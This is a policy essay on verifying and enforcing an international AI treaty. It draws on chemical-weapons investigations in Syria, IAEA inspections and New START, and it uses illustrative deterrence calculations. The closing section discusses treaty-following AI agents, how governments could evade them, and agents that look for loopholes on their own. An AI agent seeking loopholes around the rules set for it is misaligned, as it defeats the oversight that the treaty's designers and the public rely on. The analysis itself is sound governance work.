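If an investigation has already begun, a patron may be able to end it. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria. An existing fact-finding mission could determine only whether they had been used. The new investigators blamed Syrian government forces for some of the attacks. Russia repeatedly vetoed the renewal of their mandate in late 2017, and the investigation ended.

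Other governments got around the veto in June 2018 by calling a special session of all the convention's parties, where no state has a veto. The session voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Opponents argued that this amounted to rewriting the convention. They later challenged the new Investigation and Identification Team through the OPCW's budget but lost that vote 99 to 27, as Trapp reports. In April 2020 the team attributed several sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. Part of its evidence was that sarin from one attack had the same chemical signature as samples from Syria's declared stockpile (Masterson 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*).

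The rescue took about seven months, and the new team's first report came almost two years after the vote. An AI treaty should let an investigation continue until the parties vote to stop it, so that a suspect's allies can't end it by withholding a renewal. The treaty should also protect the investigation's funding. The OPCW has paid for much of its work in Syria from voluntary funds. In October 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force it to cut back that work. There is no evidence that the United States was trying to stop an investigation, but a government that wanted to could seriously hinder one by paying late.

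Suspects and their patrons can also attack the investigators' credibility. The fact-finding mission concluded that the attackers in Douma had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Syria and Russia questioned its choice of witnesses and laboratories and denied that the evidence showed an aircraft had dropped the gas cylinders. Russia was still alleging "direct forgery" in 2025, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. After the identification team's first report, China's chief arms control official called the investigation "flawed" and Syria called the team illegitimate.

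An accusation like this can be self-serving and still deserve an answer. Trapp notes that the special missions in Syria had no agreed standard of proof or terms of reference. Later discoveries support the investigators on one central point, because the OPCW now says that Assad's government continuously tried to mislead it about the extent of its chemical weapons programme. These discoveries do not settle what happened in Douma. Parties to an AI treaty should agree on the standard of proof, the methods and the choice of laboratories before the first case.

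### When the main suspects are the strongest states

No AI treaty has tested any of this, so we can only reason from these precedents. The United States and China are the most likely to be suspected of violating an AI treaty, because they have the most chips, the best engineers and the most to gain from a secret lead. Each could refuse an inspection with less risk than North Korea faced, and neither needs a stronger ally to protect it. Many smaller countries depend on one of them for chips, cloud computing or military protection, and would hesitate to file a complaint against it.

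The routes that replaced challenge inspections in chemical cases would be much less useful under an AI treaty. A secret training run has no victims whose government could invite inspectors to the site of an attack, and all the evidence may be inside the suspect's territory, as in the Iranian case. Instead of seeking an inspection, a government that suspected a rival could easily restrict chip sales to it. Such restrictions need no international finding, put none of the accuser's secrets at risk and please domestic companies that compete with the target. They might slow the rival down, but no one would learn from them whether it had broken the treaty.

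Complaints would be even less likely if both governments were breaking the rules. Suppose that exposing a hidden Chinese training run is worth 5 to Washington, and that Washington has a hidden run of its own and would lose 8 if it were exposed. If China would answer a request with one of its own, Washington gains by complaining only if it thinks the chance of being exposed in return is below 5/8, or about 63%. If Washington is keeping the rules and would lose only ordinary secrets worth 1, it gains even if China is certain to retaliate. The same calculation applies to Beijing.

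Two powers that were both cheating could have good intelligence about each other and never complain. Other parties might take their silence as a sign that the treaty was working. Routine monitoring and complaints from third countries would be the main protection against this, though the two powers' vetoes in the MIRI draft would make those complaints less effective.

Governments would also have reason to protect their allies. An American company might train a forbidden model in a friendly country's data centre, with or without the US government's knowledge. The United States might have the best intelligence about the case but be the least willing to share it, because an investigation would embarrass both governments. The treaty should therefore let inspectors follow an investigation from one country to another without requiring a new complaint in each country.

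### Letting the secretariat start investigations

If governments won't accuse each other, the treaty could let the technical secretariat begin an investigation itself. The OPCW's secretariat has no such power, as its Director-General reminded the Executive Council in October 2025 while expressing concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks. The IAEA could request the inspection in North Korea on its own authority and did so within a year of finding the discrepancy, whereas the chemical convention's parties have not requested one in 29 years. One case proves little, but it supports letting the secretariat start an investigation without waiting for a government to request it.

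The IAEA has since made little use of special inspections. The only other well-known one took place in Romania in 1992, at the government's invitation. An official who can start an investigation still depends on governments for intelligence, money and reappointment. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. His successors might therefore hesitate to investigate a major contributor to the organisation's budget.

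Limiting the Director-General to a single long term would help, as would letting the parties dismiss them only for misconduct established by an independent panel. The treaty could also require the secretariat to investigate once it had certain kinds of evidence, such as two independent indications of an undeclared cluster. The Director-General could then tell an angry government that the treaty required the investigation. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence qualified, but that is a narrower decision than whether to risk offending a government such as the United States.

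### Making inspections routine

Inspections would cause less offense if they happened every year. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. An AI treaty could give the United States and China a similar quota. Negotiators could make the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections a year the expected number and drop the requirement to give a reason.

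Routine inspections would address several of the reasons governments hesitate to request one. Retaliation would matter little if the other side was going to inspect anyway. Finding no violation would embarrass nobody, because most inspections would find none. Inspectors would also get practice, and a government that refused a visit after accepting dozens would attract attention.

Quotas would do less for detection. If China had 5,000 large buildings and one contained a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 0.4% chance of finding it. A single visit based on a tip with a 30% chance of being right would be 75 times as likely to succeed. A quota would therefore mainly let governments act on intelligence without making an accusation.

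Adding random visits might not hide the source of a tip very well either. Suppose 19 of the visits are random and one follows a tip. If inspectors find the hidden cluster, its owners will conclude that someone informed on them, because 19 random visits would have found it less than once in 250 years. If the 19 visits are instead drawn from a list of 50 buildings with unusually high power use, including the cluster's, they would have a 38% chance of reaching it. The owners could then plausibly believe that their power use had led inspectors to them.

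Two guilty governments could also agree to waste their quotas on harmless sites. Letting the technical secretariat choose a quarter of the visits would make that agreement harder to keep. New START's inspections covered only declared bases. Opening any building in the country to inspection would be a much larger concession. The quota also didn't guarantee access during a political crisis. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia stopped American inspections on its territory.

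### What a refusal proves

The last remedy is to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. The strength of this evidence depends on how often innocent governments would refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government is violating the treaty at a site, and that a guilty government would refuse an inspection 80% of the time. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| Share of innocent governments that would refuse | Probability of guilt after a refusal |
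|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the bottom row, innocent and guilty governments refuse inspections equally often, so a refusal is not evidence of guilt. Legal exceptions for national security bring a treaty closer to that situation because they give innocent governments an acceptable reason to refuse. A guilty government can then use the same exception to keep inspectors out, and its refusal will look normal.

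Inferring a violation from obstruction can be a serious mistake. Iraq's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, and many officials abroad took this as proof that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to be evasive, including a wish to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons. A government might likewise want its rivals to believe that it had a secret AI programme when it had none.

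The treaty could make refusals more informative by giving the host several ways to comply. The host could choose a full visit, a visit by inspectors from neutral countries, a count of the chips with the screens covered, or a temporary shutdown that inspectors confirm from outside. If the British trial inspections are a good guide, an innocent government could probably accept at least one of these, so rejecting all of them would be much more suspicious than rejecting only the full visit.

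Even if a government refuses every form of access, it would be safer to keep the charge of refusing inspectors separate from the charge of having a forbidden model. The refusal would breach the duty to admit inspectors, and anyone could prove it from the correspondence, but it would not prove that a forbidden model existed. The parties could act on the refusal immediately without claiming to know what was in the building. If the government later admitted inspectors and they found nothing, it would still have to answer for the delay.

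## What follows a finding of violation

An investigation produces a report, but the report alone does not establish that a party broke the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors establish the facts and governments decide whether those facts amount to a violation. Trapp explains that the convention is vague about which governments make that decision. Some negotiators insisted that each party should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. After a challenge inspection, the Council must also consider whether a violation occurred.

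### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Governments are unlikely to let inspectors decide on sanctions, even though inspectors understand the evidence better than diplomats do. Diplomats can weigh the consequences of an accusation, but their votes also reflect their alliances. So it makes sense to have inspectors assess the evidence and diplomats decide on sanctions, provided the inspectors' mandate covers everything the diplomats need to know.

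The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could not assign blame, as the organization's Council noted in February 2015. The Council did not formally find that Syria had used chemical weapons until July 2020. An AI treaty should let investigators name the responsible state from the start, because a banned training run could use rented machines in a country whose government knew nothing about it.

For some AI violations, the facts more or less settle the question, as when a report documents 800 chips in an undeclared building. The treaty could treat such a report as a finding unless the council voted to reject it, as the World Trade Organization does with its panels' reports. It is much harder to judge whether a research project would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, which is the test in the MIRI draft. Independent experts would probably judge that better than a council of governments,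 though the council could still choose the response.

Investigators in Syria asked whether they had "reasonable grounds" to believe that an attack had taken place or that someone was responsible for it. This is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt, but some cases still do not meet it. In June 2024 the fact-finding mission reported on claims that Islamic State had used chemical weapons against Syrian soldiers in 2017. The mission did not find reasonable grounds because it lacked medical records and could not verify specific claims, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*.

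One standard may not suit every response. The error-cost formula for opening an investigation also applies here. Suppose that a real violation causes 50 units of harm if nothing is done, and that each response below would prevent all of it. The figures are invented.

| Response | Harm done if the party is innocent | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 2% |
| Temporary shutdown | 10 | 17% |
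| Surrender of the chips | 50 | 50% |
| Military strike | 450 | 90% |

The MIRI draft sets nearly the same standard of evidence for a challenge inspection ("credible information") as for military action ("credible evidence"), and it sets no standard for the Executive Council's finding of a violation.

### The chemical convention's responses

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which is Article XII of the treaty, provides for increasingly serious responses:

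1. The Executive Council asks the party to correct the problem by a deadline.
2. If the party fails to do so, the Conference of all parties may restrict or suspend its rights under the convention until it complies.
3. If banned activities could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the parties.
4. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

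Trapp points out that collective measures do not include force, because only the Security Council can order force under the UN Charter. They are also only recommendations, so each government decides whether to carry them out. The Conference does not have to try the steps in order, and in urgent and grave cases the Executive Council can go straight to the UN.

### How the steps worked against Syria

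On July 9, 2020, three months after investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks near the town of Ltamenah, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons connected with the attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at two airbases, as Masterson reported.

The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks*. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained. Syria attended only as an observer, according to the OPCW's report of the session, so it could not vote on its own case.

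Iran (2020) called the investigators' mandate to assign blame illegal. China's *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) objected that some governments had forced that mandate through by a vote two years earlier. Accepting this objection would have given Syria's allies a veto, since they were never going to join a consensus against Syria.

After Syria missed the deadline, al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* doubted that suspending the country's rights would make it comply, and warned that Syria might retaliate by making investigations harder. Referring the case to the Security Council looked no better, because Russia could veto any action.

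The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights on April 21, 2021, the first time it had done this to any member (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a party with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Another 57 parties were absent, had lost their vote because of unpaid dues or had not registered. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it received 85%. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 193 parties, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and fallen 42 short.

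In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that parties stop certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria. This was the first use of the convention's clause on collective measures, according to the OPCW (2023). The Conference also sent the decision to the General Assembly and the Security Council and urged them to act. By then more than six and a half years had passed since the attacks. If the computing needed to train a model falls threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train at the start of such a delay would take less than a thousandth of that by the end.

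Bashar al-Assad's government never met the demands of 2020. Syria began to cooperate after he fell from power in December 2024, so the sanctions did not achieve their main purpose, although they may have discouraged other governments. Losing voting rights has little effect on a government when an ally such as Russia can still vote.

The suspension did give Syria's new government something to regain. The original decision required Syria to complete every measure before its rights could be restored. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore them on the basis of "any progress made", while stating that it set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on July 9, 2026. According to DW, the proposal had 67 sponsors and cited a "significant change in circumstances".

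Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* notes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the technical secretariat were still open ten days before the decision to restore Syria's rights. It also stresses that the decision does not excuse the people responsible for the attacks or declare Syria's account complete. Rewarding partial progress was probably sensible, since a government that must resolve every issue before regaining any rights has less reason to start. An AI treaty could provide for restoring rights in stages, for example when a party opens the site, when it hands over its records and when inspectors have accounted for every chip.

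### When the violators were the great powers

The United States and Russia also broke a central rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and nobody suspended their rights. Both had to destroy their chemical weapons by April 29, 2012, a deadline that already included a five-year extension. At the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed about 60% of its roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 90% of its 28,000, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Libya was going to be late too, after equipment failure, UN sanctions and a civil war.

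The Executive Council did not consider Article XII a workable option. In December 2011 the Conference instead used its general power to deal with any matter under the convention. It told the countries concerned to finish destroying their stockpiles as soon as possible, submit plans with completion dates and report their progress regularly. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years late.

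Iran voted against the arrangement in 2011. It wanted the Conference to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the UN and set a short time limit. Iran took the opposite position in 2020, when Syria was accused, but its earlier objection was still fair because the treaty's strongest members had missed a binding deadline and were given more time.

There is still a good case for this leniency. The article quotes the lawyer Malgosia Fitzmaurice, who says such procedures aim to bring a state back into compliance "without accusing it of wrongdoing". A penalty can persuade a government to comply, but it doesn't provide the equipment or money the government may need to do so. Albania missed its 2007 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out, and finished the work within about three months. Russia needed money as well as time. In 2002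 the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included destroying chemical weapons.

Help also makes it easier for governments to be honest. The United States openly said that it would miss the deadline, and it might have been less open if the admission had meant losing its vote. If an AI treaty punished every late register of chips, governments would have a reason to submit tidy but false ones.

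But the delays did not give Washington or Moscow a new weapon, and inspectors knew where the declared stockpiles were. By contrast, a government training a forbidden model gains from every extra month it is given. An AI treaty could therefore offer help to a party that reported the problem itself, admits inspectors and keeps the affected chips switched off until it has solved the problem. A government that hid the chips should not get the same treatment.

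### What the MIRI draft would do to a violator

If the Executive Council finds that a party has violated the treaty, Article XI, paragraph 3 of the draft allows it to require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make that party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

Taking the hardware is the most useful of these, because it punishes the violator and makes the offence harder to repeat. But it works only if the violator hands over the chips, and a copy of the finished model may already be elsewhere. The draft also mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. At declared sites, this would not require the violator's cooperation, but smuggled chips might lack the feature. Neither Washington nor Beijing would be happy to let the other help decide whether its data centres kept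 running. Scher and colleagues also warn that the current remote technology probably has security flaws.

Trade restrictions could be another penalty. The draft allows AI chip sales between parties but strictly limits sales to outsiders, so the Council could treat a violator as an outsider until it complied. Chips typically last only a few years, so this would gradually hurt a country that imports them. It would hurt China less, because China is developing its own supply chain.

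All of this depends on the Council reaching agreement. If its consensus rule also covers findings, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself and so block any extra monitoring, confiscation or joint call for sanctions.

On a council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser as the only judge. A panel of experts from other countries could make the finding instead, and the treaty could make some consequences automatic, such as more inspections and a halt to chip imports. Both powers would have to accept this before knowing which of them would be accused first.

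### Protective actions

A single country can impose sanctions without a vote, and Article XII of the draft lets a party use force without one too. A party may act alone if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

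The article also requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to change a regime or take territory. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and what would end it. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

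The list of things to try first does not include a challenge inspection. This is a serious omission, because an inspection might show that the suspicion was wrong. If an AI treaty mentions force at all, it should allow force only after the suspect has refused an inspection or refused to stop a violation that inspectors found.

A country that believes another has misused these powers can complain under Article XI. The attacker then has the usual five days to explain itself. Article XII also requires the Council to review every protective action. If the Council decides that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, with restrictions, confiscation or sanctions.

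Suppose the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil and Brazil complained. The United States could veto a finding against itself. The bombs might also have destroyed evidence. Investigators could count the wrecked chips but might never learn what the chips had been computing. The treaty should require the attacker to give its evidence to an independent panel, which would judge whether that evidence justified the attack when the attacker ordered it.

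The veto also makes force more attractive. If China broke the rules, it could block any collective response by the Council, but not American sanctions or an American strike. The draft therefore makes joint pressure hardest to apply to the two countries where it is most needed, and leaves their rivals with unilateral measures.

### Could enforcement start a war?

Enforcing the treaty with an American strike on a Chinese data centre could lead to a war between two nuclear powers. China would have promised not to retaliate against a justified protective action, but it would surely deny that the strike was justified. It might also attack first if it expected a strike.

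Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. They think that stating the threat of force, which other treaties leave unstated, makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty set limits. They set short deadlines for answers, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before they act. They think force must remain available against a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would benefit it.

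The precedents cited for enforcement by force are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments do use force against suspected weapons programmes. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so the examples are weak evidence about a strike on China or the United States.

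The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Governments disagree about whether this right covers a threat that has not yet led to an attack. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliation.

The thresholds calculated earlier also depend on how much harm a government expects from a violation. With that harm set at 50, a military strike required a 90% probability of guilt. A government that fears human extinction might set it at 5,000, which would lower its threshold to about 8%, and more than nine in ten of its strikes could then hit innocent targets. Leaving force out of the treaty would not stop such a government, but the draft's permission to use force would give it a text to cite. The treaty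 could remove that permission and keep the limits on force by stating that nothing in it authorises force and that any party that uses force must explain itself to the panel.

### When does cheating stop paying?

A government that is considering a violation has to think about the whole procedure, because it escapes punishment if any stage fails. If *a* is the chance that someone becomes suspicious, *b* the chance that an investigation then opens, *c* the chance that it finds proof, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating, then the treaty deters the violation when

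*a* × *b* × *c* × *F* > *G*.

The table gives the penalty needed under different assumptions. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates.

| Case | Suspicion | Investigation | Proof | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 17 × the gain |
| Better intelligence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9 × the gain |
| Better inspections | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 11 × the gain |
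| Investigations nearly always open | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 × the gain |

Improving the decision to investigate would help most, because it is the weakest stage. A blocking rule might raise the probability of an investigation, but only if somebody files a complaint. That probability could be well below 0.2, since the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have never been used.

The formula assumes that a penalty always follows proof of a violation. If a penalty follows only three times in ten, the figure in the last row rises from about 4 to 12. If the violator can veto the penalty, no penalty written into the treaty is large enough to deter it, and only actions that other countries take on their own can.

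Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence too. Suppose a violator has a 6% chance of being punished, as in the starting case, and a party that keeps the rules has a 2% chance. Cheating then adds only four percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the penalty must be 25 times the gain from cheating to deter it, instead of 17 times. A low standard of proof can therefore reduce deterrence if it leads to many wrongful punishments.

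Taking away the violator's gain lowers the penalty needed to deter violations. If inspectors who find proof can ensure that the violator loses the model and any advantage from it, the penalty in the last row needs to be only about 2.7 times the gain. This is a reason to act quickly, before anyone copies or uses the model.

The formula also treats the stages as independent, although strong evidence makes an investigation more likely both to open and to succeed. And it assumes that a government compares gains and losses calmly. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent military superiority might think no penalty could outweigh the gain, or that nobody would be able to impose one afterwards. To stop such a government, a treaty would have to make the violation hard to carry out.

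### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to follow instructions except where an instruction would breach a particular treaty. An agent that managed a government's data centres would refuse to start a training run above the treaty's limit or to falsify the register of chips. The article argues that governments could then make largely self-enforcing commitments, with less intrusive monitoring of what they tell their agents to do.

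The idea would matter more as governments handed more of their work to such agents. A secret project that could not use them would need more human engineers, each of whom might reveal it. The article also proposes that international law treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame a violation on its software.

The article says the idea depends on solving several technical, legal and political problems. An agent would have to interpret the treaty, and lawyers often disagree about what a treaty means. It could refuse only what it recognised as a breach, so a government could divide a banned run into small jobs and give each to an agent that knew nothing about the others.

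A government set on cheating could also use an ordinary agent for the secret work and show inspectors the treaty-following one. Other parties would need to check which agents it was running, which they could not do at a hidden site. The proposal is therefore more promising against officials who break the rules through haste or ignorance, and agents that look for loopholes on their own, than against a deliberate state programme. It covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work.
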